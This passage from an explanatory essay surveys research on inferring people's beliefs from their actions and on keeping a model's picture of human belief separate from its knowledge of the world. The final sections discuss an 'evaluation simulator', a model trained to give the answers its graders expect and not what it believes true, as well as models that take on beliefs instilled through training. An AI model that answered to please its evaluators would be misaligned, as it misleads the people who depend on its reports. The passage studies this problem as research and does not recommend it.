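They tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. At each step, the animal can wait, walk or press a button to open a box. It understands how the task works but is wrong about some of the probabilities. For example, food appears in the first box with a probability of 15% per step and disappears with a probability of 5%, but the animal believes the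 figures are 20% and 10%.

The method uses a record of everything the animal saw and did over 5,000 steps, and alternates between two calculations. The first treats the current estimate of the animal's assumptions and costs as correct, and works out what the animal probably believed at each step. The second adjusts that estimate to make the animal's actions more probable given those beliefs.

The inferred beliefs about the food correlated strongly with the animal's real ones, moment by moment. When Wu and colleagues built a second simulated animal from the estimates, it pressed, walked and waited about as often as the first.

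However, the estimates contained two errors that cancelled out. The method overestimated how often the animal expected to find food, which should have led to more button presses. It also overestimated how much the animal disliked pressing the button, which offset the increase. Wu and colleagues expect such errors to shrink with more data. That is reasonable for a simulated animal that plans exactly as the method assumes, but a real animal may not plan that way.

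### The person who walks past the restaurant

The two cancelling errors are a mild form of the main obstacle to inferring beliefs. Suppose the restaurant is open today, and a woman walks past it. She may be hungry and think that it's closed, or she may know that it's open and not be hungry. With the same probabilities as in the earlier example, Bayes' rule gives:

| Wants a meal? | Thinks it is open? | Before she acts | If she tries the door | If she walks past |
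|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 86% | 3% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 5% | 32% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 5% | 32% |
| No | No | 25% | 5% | 32% |

Walking past nearly rules out the first row and leaves the other three equally likely. They remain equally likely even if she walks past every day for a year, as long as her appetite and belief don't change. Choosing between them would not make an action predictor more accurate, since all three give the same forecast.

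The rows lead to different forecasts once something changes. If the owner puts up a large "open" sign, the woman in the second row goes in and the woman in the third row keeps walking. A model that had attributed the second-row woman's behaviour to a lack of appetite would wrongly predict that she keeps walking too, although it had predicted her behaviour perfectly for a year.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a general preference for simple explanations doesn't settle such cases. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and false beliefs. An explanation of the person's behaviour $\pi$ is any pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

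Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. The observer in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every situation, so even a perfect predictor of actions could not identify the person's reward function from behaviour alone.

Nobody would take such a planner seriously, but it is hard to reject on grounds of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation can be turned into the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a little extra code. So no explanation can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

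- the person wants nothing, and simply behaves this way;
- the person wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly;
- the person wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and fails every time.

A fourth problem affects sensible explanations. If we reverse both the goals and the planning in the best account of a person, we get someone who wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. This reversed account predicts the same behaviour and needs hardly any extra code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a hungry woman who walks into a restaurant from one who hates meals and fails to avoid them.

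Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly which actions count as mistakes. They cite evidence that judgments about rationality differ between cultures and even within one person. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if all the explanations were equally simple, simplicity would give no reason to prefer the sensible one.

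Baker and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that people plan more or less rationally, which excludes the absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning one that observation alone can't justify. They suggest that people share such assumptions, which would explain why we often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem shows that a model can't learn to infer beliefs just by getting better at prediction and preferring simple explanations, but it doesn't rule out inferring them with the help of normative assumptions.

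### Assumptions that separate beliefs from goals

A belief is *identifiable* if different beliefs would produce different data. Four kinds of added information can make beliefs identifiable when actions alone don't, though each depends on an assumption that may be false.

If we know that the woman is hungry, her walking past an open restaurant is good evidence that she thinks it's closed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning for inferring what people want and believe. In their tennis example, the server is known to want to win, so her choice of serve reveals what she believes about her chances. But a father who serves gently to his young daughter may want a long rally, and a model that assumes he wants to win will infer that he has strange beliefs about tennis.

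An observer can watch how the same person acts when she knows different things. If the woman goes in as soon as the sign appears, she was probably hungry and misinformed. This inference fails if she doesn't notice the sign, or if she happens to get hungry on the day it goes up. Rawat and Rust explain that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify her goals, but only if the observer has the right account of how people plan. Variety can't replace that account, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

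**Stated beliefs.** The simplest approach is to ask the woman whether the restaurant is open. But her answer is also an action, so we have to assume that she is trying to tell the truth. She may also say one thing and act on another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a study of the beliefs that language models state, tests for this. If people act only on their beliefs and have told us those beliefs in full, the rule $P(a \mid b, w) = P(a \mid b)$ from the argument about Dana should hold with the stated belief in place of $b$. Suppose a group of commuters all say they are 90% sure the bridge is open, but 5% of them take the tunnel on days when the bridge is open and 30% on days when it is closed. Their answers leave out something related to the closure that affects their choices, perhaps because some of them heard the radio and didn't mention it.

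A record of the barrier and the U-turns shows that the bridge was closed, so the model can recognise that anyone who believed it was open was wrong. But the record doesn't show what each driver had heard. Many economic models fill this gap by assuming that people's beliefs match the facts. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption about beliefs can fit behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what people want. For instance, if a hungry woman walks past an open restaurant because she thinks it is closed, a model that assumes she knows it is open will infer that she isn't hungry.

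Combining several of these may still not be enough to predict what someone will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. We know that it wants the best outcome, always chooses what it thinks best, and has learned exactly how well each treatment works for its usual patients. We also have complete records of the results. Now it has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure.

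Two internal models fit the old records equally well. In one, A works for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. We can't tell from the records which model the AI has, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose. But the records do limit the advantage the AI sees in B to between −40 and +80 percentage points. In other examples, the limits are narrow enough to rule out a choice. The mathematics doesn't depend on how the decision-maker works inside, so it also applies to a human doctor with the same goal and knowledge.

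### Good forecasts without the hidden causes

All of these methods build in a variable for the agent's beliefs, or at least for its internal model. A general-purpose language model has no such built-in variable. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *CIVWORLDBENCH* that the models that forecast behaviour best were not the best at inferring what lies behind it.

The researchers used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. The game's own AI controlled the 3 to 10 civilizations in each of 475 simulated worlds. At 1,900 points in these games, the researchers gave language models written reports on the current position and two earlier ones, with a summary of events in between. The models forecast quantities such as each civilization's wealth and number of cities. They also ranked the civilizations on four hidden traits (aggression, expansion, interest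 in trade and preference for building) and inferred hidden rules, such as how often disasters happen. Finally, the models predicted what would happen if the researchers changed something in the game, and the researchers checked these predictions by making the change and continuing the game.

The game records its own hidden settings, so every answer can be checked. These are the results for four of the eleven models, in the worlds where they saw reports on every civilization:

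| Model | Quantity forecasts | Ranking traits | Inferring rules | Direction of a change's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | .37 | 50% | 44% | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | .34 | 50% | 43% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | .33 | 54% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | .27 | 56% | 50% | 63% |
| Simple baseline | 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The forecast score measures how much better a model's forecasts are than ones that just extend recent trends, and the researchers estimate that the highest achievable score is about .68. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 made the best forecasts of all eleven models but ranked traits no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked traits best, but its forecasts were clearly worse than theirs.

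Eighty turns of play reveal little about the traits, which helps explain the 56% accuracy. Even a statistical method with access to much more detailed records reached only 59%. The hidden rules were easier to infer. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual about the game, its accuracy on the rules rose from 50% to 70%.

The mismatch probably arises because a civilization's wealth next century depends mostly on its wealth now. A model can forecast that wealth well without knowing whether the civilization is aggressive, much as the network trained on planets predicted their positions without learning the forces. The hidden causes matter more for decisions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared game plans made with a language model's advice to plans that the player had reviewed itself. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the game score by an average of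 1.40 and 1.28 points, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66. With only four advisers, however, this is weak evidence that inferring hidden causes makes a model's advice more useful.

Li and colleagues call the questions about traits and rules "belief inference", but the beliefs are the language model's own beliefs about the game. The traits are closer to goals than to beliefs, and none of the questions are about whether a civilization is mistaken. The players are also programs, not people. A closer test of inferring false beliefs would use a version of the game in which civilizations act on outdated maps. When one attacks a city it wrongly believes is undefended, researchers could ask a model to predict the attack and to say how many defenders the attacker expects and how many there really are.

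## Keeping models of human belief apart from knowledge of the world

Most models that predict human actions have no built-in model of human beliefs. They might still learn to represent people's mistaken beliefs separately from the facts, since using both makes people easier to predict. If they don't, developers might be able to train them to do so.

### Agents that miss a swap

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tested whether a network could learn about false beliefs just by watching others act. They trained simulated agents to move around a small grid with walls and coloured objects. Each agent saw only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it, but could remember what it had seen. It earned the most reward by going first to a marked square and then to its favourite of four objects. One time in ten, the four objects changed places when the agent reached the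 marked square. The agent often changed course if it saw this happen. If the change was out of view, it made the same next move as it would have otherwise, so it might head back to where its favourite used to be.

The researchers trained a second network, the ToMnet (short for "theory of mind network"), to predict what the agents would do. Its input included the whole grid, with every swap, and four earlier episodes of each agent, from which it could infer the agent's favourite object. The researchers trained it on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others.

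Their main test copied the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which a child predicts where a character will look for belongings that were moved while she was away. In the grid version, an agent passed its favourite object on the way to the marked square, and the objects then swapped places in or out of its view. The ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would turn back much less often after a swap they could see, and would mostly behave as if nothing had changed after one they couldn't. But it also predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agents' next move, when they had none, so it slightly overestimated what the agents knew. When the researchers mixed agents with different fields of view, the ToMnet inferred from each agent's past behaviour how far it could see.

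A network could make these predictions without modeling any agent's beliefs, by using a rule such as "changes more than two squares away don't affect the next move." The researchers were surprised that the ToMnet made much the same predictions even when it had never seen a swap in training. That result fits the simpler explanation, because a network can learn from ordinary episodes that an agent responds to what is near it.

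The ToMnet's longer forecasts are better evidence, because it also predicted that agents who had missed a swap would correct their course later. Forecasting the whole path is easier with both the old location, where the agent goes first, and the new one, where it ends up. But the ToMnet didn't have to discover the true locations, because they were in its input.

The original ToMnet also could not report what an agent believed. Rabinowitz and colleagues added this ability by training the agents to state where they thought each object was, then training the ToMnet to predict those statements from behaviour. This worked, but it required thousands of labelled beliefs of a kind nobody has for real people. The researchers note that without such labels it is hard to extract any belief that doesn't soon affect what the agent does.

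### A character's view and the narrator's view

Researchers have looked for separate beliefs in the internal activity of language models. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps it for almond milk, which Noor sees in one version of the story but not in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" followed each story.

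Zhu and colleagues fed the stories and statements to Mistral-7B, a small open model, and fitted linear probes to its attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some probes were trained to predict whether the statement was true from the viewpoint of an all-knowing observer, and others whether it was true from Noor's. Many heads contained the observer's answer. Most contained nothing useful for predicting Noor's, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it correctly more than 80% of the time.

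Whether the statement is true from Noor's point of view depends on both what is in the pitcher and whether she saw the swap. If the network represented these facts only as two separate signals, a linear probe couldn't reverse its answer about the pitcher when she missed the swap. It could classify at most three of the four possible cases correctly, or 75% if they are equally common. An accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that the network had already combined the facts into something like Noor's point of view.

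The researchers then tested whether these representations affect the model's answers. They shifted the activity of the heads in various directions while the model answered questions about what a character believes, choosing between two options each time:

| Shift in internal activity | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
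| In a random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true for the observer" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

With no shift, the model did worse than guessing on questions about characters who had missed the change. It usually answered with what was true in the story, as if the character knew everything that had happened. This is the opposite of adopting a human mistake. The simulated pupils who corrected themselves too easily were too accurate in a similar way.

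The last row shows that the internal difference between the two viewpoints can affect the answer. But the shift might simply make the model favor whichever option is false in the story, which would raise accuracy when the character missed the change and lower it when she saw it. The gain in the table (33 points) is much larger than the loss (10 points), which is evidence against this cruder explanation. When the model had to infer a belief from what the character did, though, the same shift raised accuracy from 22% to 44% for false beliefs and lowered it from 91% to 61% for true ones, mostly exchanging one kind of error for another.

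Inferring beliefs from actions was hard for larger models of the time too. GPT-4 correctly identified a character's false belief 98% of the time when the story described what the character had seen, but only 53% of the time when it had to infer the belief from the character's action.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a step-by-step mechanism for the easier task. Suppose Ana fills a jug with milk and Raj fills a bottle with juice, and neither knows what the other did. According to the proposal, the model:

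1. gives each character, object and content a tag for its order of appearance, so Ana, the jug and the milk are each tagged as the first of their kind;
2. links the tags into triples, such as first character, first object, first content;
3. when someone asks what Ana thinks is in the jug, uses the tags for "Ana" and "jug" to find the matching triple and retrieve the tag of the content;
4. uses that tag to find the word "milk", which it gives as the answer.

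The researchers tested this account by checking whether its variables correspond to representations inside the network. If the account is right, the model stores each belief with a label for the person who holds it. It could then keep both Noor's belief that the milk is oat and the coworker's belief that it is almond, without either overwriting the other and without needing to work out which is correct.

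In all these stories the narrator is reliable and states every relevant fact, so the view of the "all-knowing observer" in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues is the same as the narrator's. Zhu and colleagues interpret the probes for the observer's view as reading the model's own belief. But the result would be the same if the model separately tracked what Noor thinks and what the narrator says. Separating these two people's beliefs doesn't show that the model has an estimate of the truth that could differ from the narrator's. Testing that would require stories in which the narrator is wrong about something the model could work out from other evidence.

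Ordinary text is also less explicit about who believes what. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone with this belief would think, even though no narrator has described the author or called the belief false.

### When nothing marks a belief as someone else's

A language model can pick up a belief from text that expresses it without saying whose it is. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on brief reactions written from a single belief about oneself, such as being worthless or incapable. The experiment draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that one such core belief shapes what people notice, how they explain events and whether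 they try. The models then answered a questionnaire developed by clinicians. On every level of the questionnaire that the training hadn't covered, their answers moved 14 to 24 percentage points towards the trained belief. General gloominess or cheerfulness didn't explain the change, nor did similarity between the questions and the training text.

So the models learned not only the reactions but also to answer as if they held the belief that would produce them. The conditions favoured adoption, because a model can't check beliefs about the self against a record of outcomes, and every training example expressed the same belief. This is much like the false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted with thousands of consistent documents. But it suggests that a model can infer a belief from behaviour quite well and then apply it to itself. Labelling each statement with the person who made it might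 prevent this.

### Recording who said what

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build a training method on such labels. Bengio and colleagues had outlined the design, called Scientist AI, the year before. Its central component is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, the system rewrites every record in its data into one of two forms. The first records a communication act, stating who said or published something and when. The second, plain factual form, is for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. The predictor also uses it for hypotheses whose truth it has to estimate.

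Take the popular but false claim that people use only 10% of their brains. The system would handle it as follows:

1. **Labelling.** A sentence on a health website becomes "This website stated in 2019 that people use only 10% of their brains." The record is true, although the claim isn't. The measurements from a brain scan go in as plain facts.
2. **Explaining.** A learned component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for what the website wrote. One of them must be the claim itself in plain factual form: "People use only 10% of their brains." Others might be "An old advertisement made this figure popular" or "Health websites copy from each other."
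3. **Estimating.** The predictor gives each of these statements a probability. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit all the records together, including the scans.
4. **Answering.** A user can ask whether the next health website will repeat the claim, and get a high probability. The user can also ask whether people use only 10% of their brains, and should get a low one.

Step 2 is the main difference from next-word prediction. Bengio and colleagues argue that their system would lose nothing by this change, because it could still predict the next word by estimating the probability of statements such as "The website's next word was 'brains'".

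The labels don't settle what to conclude from the claims. Suppose 20 websites make this one, and that a website discussing the subject would do so 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Suppose also that the scans are 100 times more likely if the claim is false. Starting from even odds, and with $k$ websites that reached their view independently,

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{data})} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{k} \times \frac{1}{100}.$$

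If all 20 websites investigated the claim independently, the probability that it is true is about 97%. If they all copied one advertisement, then $k = 1$ and the probability is 1.5%. The labelled records could be identical in both cases, so the predictor also has to learn who copies whom. The names and dates in the labels would help.

### Whether facts explain what people say

The design relies on an assumption that Bengio and colleagues call *factual latent dominance* ("latent" means not directly recorded in the data). They consider many possible causal models, which are programs that specify how each thing depends on its causes. They assume that, with enough data, the most probable of these programs will typically give a central role to facts about the world, not just to who said what.

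Part of the argument is that facts cause most of what people say, so a program that includes one fact, such as a bridge being closed, can explain what many drivers say. A program without that fact needs a separate account of each setting, which makes it longer, and the system starts with a preference for short programs. Facts also constrain each other. A bridge can't be both open and closed, but one person can say that it is open while another says that it is closed, and accurate records of both statements will be true.

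This is a good argument for claims like the bridge closure, where people say what they say mainly because it is true. It is much weaker for an error that nearly everyone shares. The popularity of the 10% figure best explains the 20 websites, and Bengio and colleagues would count that popularity as a fact, because they treat everything except communication acts as factual, including people's mental states. So facts could dominate, as they assume, even when the truth of the claim explains almost nothing.

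The preference for short explanations doesn't help much either, because a widespread belief is as short an explanation as a widespread truth. Krestnikov's models, which had neither labelled data nor an Explainer, did not favor the truth over most of the consistent false rules.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the system needn't accept a consensus. It treats a theory that scientists assert as a hypothesis, and compares it with its rivals by how well each fits the direct observations. When such observations exist, this is an advantage over next-word prediction. A few good brain scans can outweigh many websites, provided that the system has learned that the websites copied each other. If the records would be equally likely whether the claim is true or false, they don't change the estimate, as in the town where nobody hears about the closure. Bengio and colleagues don't promise more than this,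 since they call a predictor "honest" if it reports the probability that its data and starting assumptions support, even if that turns out to be wrong.

The labelling is another weak point, because Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Their example of a statement that belongs in plain factual form is that the Earth orbits the Sun. This is true, but astronomers inferred it from many measurements, so someone had to decide that it was well enough established. Someone making the same decision in 1700 might have labelled some false physics as fact.

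Labelling a false statement as fact would be a serious mistake, because the mathematics gives every statement recorded as fact a probability of 1, which no later evidence can lower. Bengio and colleagues expect labelling errors to be rare. They would label most sources as communication acts by default, check the data for suspicious observations, and have the system express more uncertainty where the stakes are high.

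Caution about what to record as fact has a drawback, because most measurements reach a dataset through a person's report, such as a chemist writing down a reading. If the system records the reading as a fact, it also records any error from a faulty instrument as fact. If it records only that the chemist reported the reading, it has fewer facts to check popular opinion against.

### What a factual statement refers to

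Even with perfect labels, the predictor could learn to use the variable named "People use only 10% of their brains" for something closely related, such as "Educated people accept that we use only 10% of our brains," instead of for a fact about brains. In many areas, including much of history and politics, nearly all the records are communication acts, so a variable that tracked accepted opinion would explain them well. Herrmann and Levinstein's worry that a probe may track a group's opinion instead of the truth applies here too.

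Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor gets practice in judging plain factual statements, even in areas where the data contain none, because the Explainer must always propose the claim itself. This ensures that the variable exists and is trained but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't determine what the variable means.

Their other reply, which they call *semantic anchoring*, is that the same words name a claim whether a website makes it or the system considers it as a hypothesis. The variable has to fit paraphrases and translations of the claim, statements that follow from or contradict it, and any relevant measurements. A variable with a hidden second meaning would fit some of these badly, or would need a longer program to handle the exceptions. They say the system should report uncertainty or decline to answer where the anchoring is weak.

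This reply depends mainly on measurements. People who share a false theory also paraphrase it, translate it and draw conclusions from it, and their statements can be consistent with one another. Language tests would then fail to distinguish "true" from "accepted by experts". The two differ only where an observation conflicts with what the experts say. So the anchoring is strongest where text alone already contains good evidence of the truth, and weakest for errors that nobody has yet had reason to question.

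Bengio and colleagues say experiments still have to test these premises. They suggest comparing the system's answers to factual questions with its answers to questions about what people say, checking that paraphrases get the same answer, and testing areas where the training data contained mostly communication acts. A more direct test could use an artificial world in which every speaker holds the same false belief. Researchers could add contradicting measurements one at a time and count how many it takes to change the system's factual answer. If the answer never changed while the system still predicted the speakers well, its factual variable would be tracking their opinion.

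### An impossibility theorem

Developers might instead try to secure the separation by asking a model factual questions and rewarding correct answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on what such feedback can guarantee. They call an answer honest if it is the one that the model itself considers most probable. If $Y$ is the thing in question, $o$ is what the model observes and $P_A$ stands for the model's own probabilities, the answer $y$ is honest when

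$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}.$$

The alternative is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer that it expects the evaluator to mark as correct.

Suppose developers ask the traffic model each morning whether the bridge is open, and mark its answers against the council's website. On every morning used for training, the website is right. Later there comes a morning when engineers have closed the bridge and nobody has updated the website:

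| | Mornings used for training | Website out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | Correct answer, full marks | "Closed" |
| Evaluation simulator | Correct answer, full marks | "Open" |

The proof generalises this example. During training, the goals of stating the truth and matching the evaluator lead to exactly the same best answers. If the training method treats all models with full marks equally, it may produce a model with either goal. So if the evaluator would be wrong in any situation outside training, perfect feedback during training can't guarantee an honest model.

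A companion theorem gives a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, every model that scores as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the website always lists closures a day late, the best-scoring answer on the first day of a closure is "open". Mistakes without a pattern are less harmful. If random typing errors affect 5% of the entries, the truth is still the best guess at what the website will show, so the honest answer is still the best one. Shared and random errors in training data differ in the same way.

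Both theorems concern idealised models that always find the best-scoring answer in the situations considered. Friedl and colleagues also assume that:

- the feedback depends only on the model's behaviour and on things the developers can observe;
- the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the meaning of every question is clear;
- the model makes no mistakes about what it directly observes.

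The theorem about perfect feedback also assumes that training doesn't favor any of the models that do equally well. Real training might, since a network's design and the way it learns can make one solution easier to reach than another. The theorem therefore shows that training could produce the simulator, but not how likely that is. An honest model needs only an estimate of the bridge, while a simulator also needs a model of the website, so honesty might be the simpler solution. However, a model already trained on human text has had a lot of practice at predicting what people will say.

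The theorem is compatible with a network keeping its model of human belief separate from its model of the world. The simulator that Friedl and colleagues construct in their proof has an accurate picture of the world, which includes both the closed bridge and the website that lists it as open, but it gives the website's answer. The model therefore repeats the council's error even though its own picture of the world is correct, and the dispatcher still sends the ambulance the wrong way. The theorem shows that a perfect score on questions people can check doesn't prove that the model will also answer from its picture of the world on questions they can't. It doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback based on a model's internal activity.

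They also write that their results apply to Scientist AI. The two papers share an author, Francis Rhys Ward, but reach different conclusions because they assume different things about training. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the predictor gives the correct probability for every statement, including statements about things nobody observed. Such an objective would give an honest predictor and a simulator different scores, so the theorem about perfect feedback wouldn't apply.

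Requiring such an objective doesn't show how to build one, though. We can use the training data only to check how well the predictor accounts for the records. If a variable named "The bridge is closed" tracked what the council would announce, it would fit those records as well as one that tracked the bridge itself, as long as the announcements were correct. Bengio and colleagues would rely on semantic anchoring to exclude such a variable, and they accept that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge. A record of cars turning round at the barrier on a morning when the website said "open" would distinguish the two meanings.
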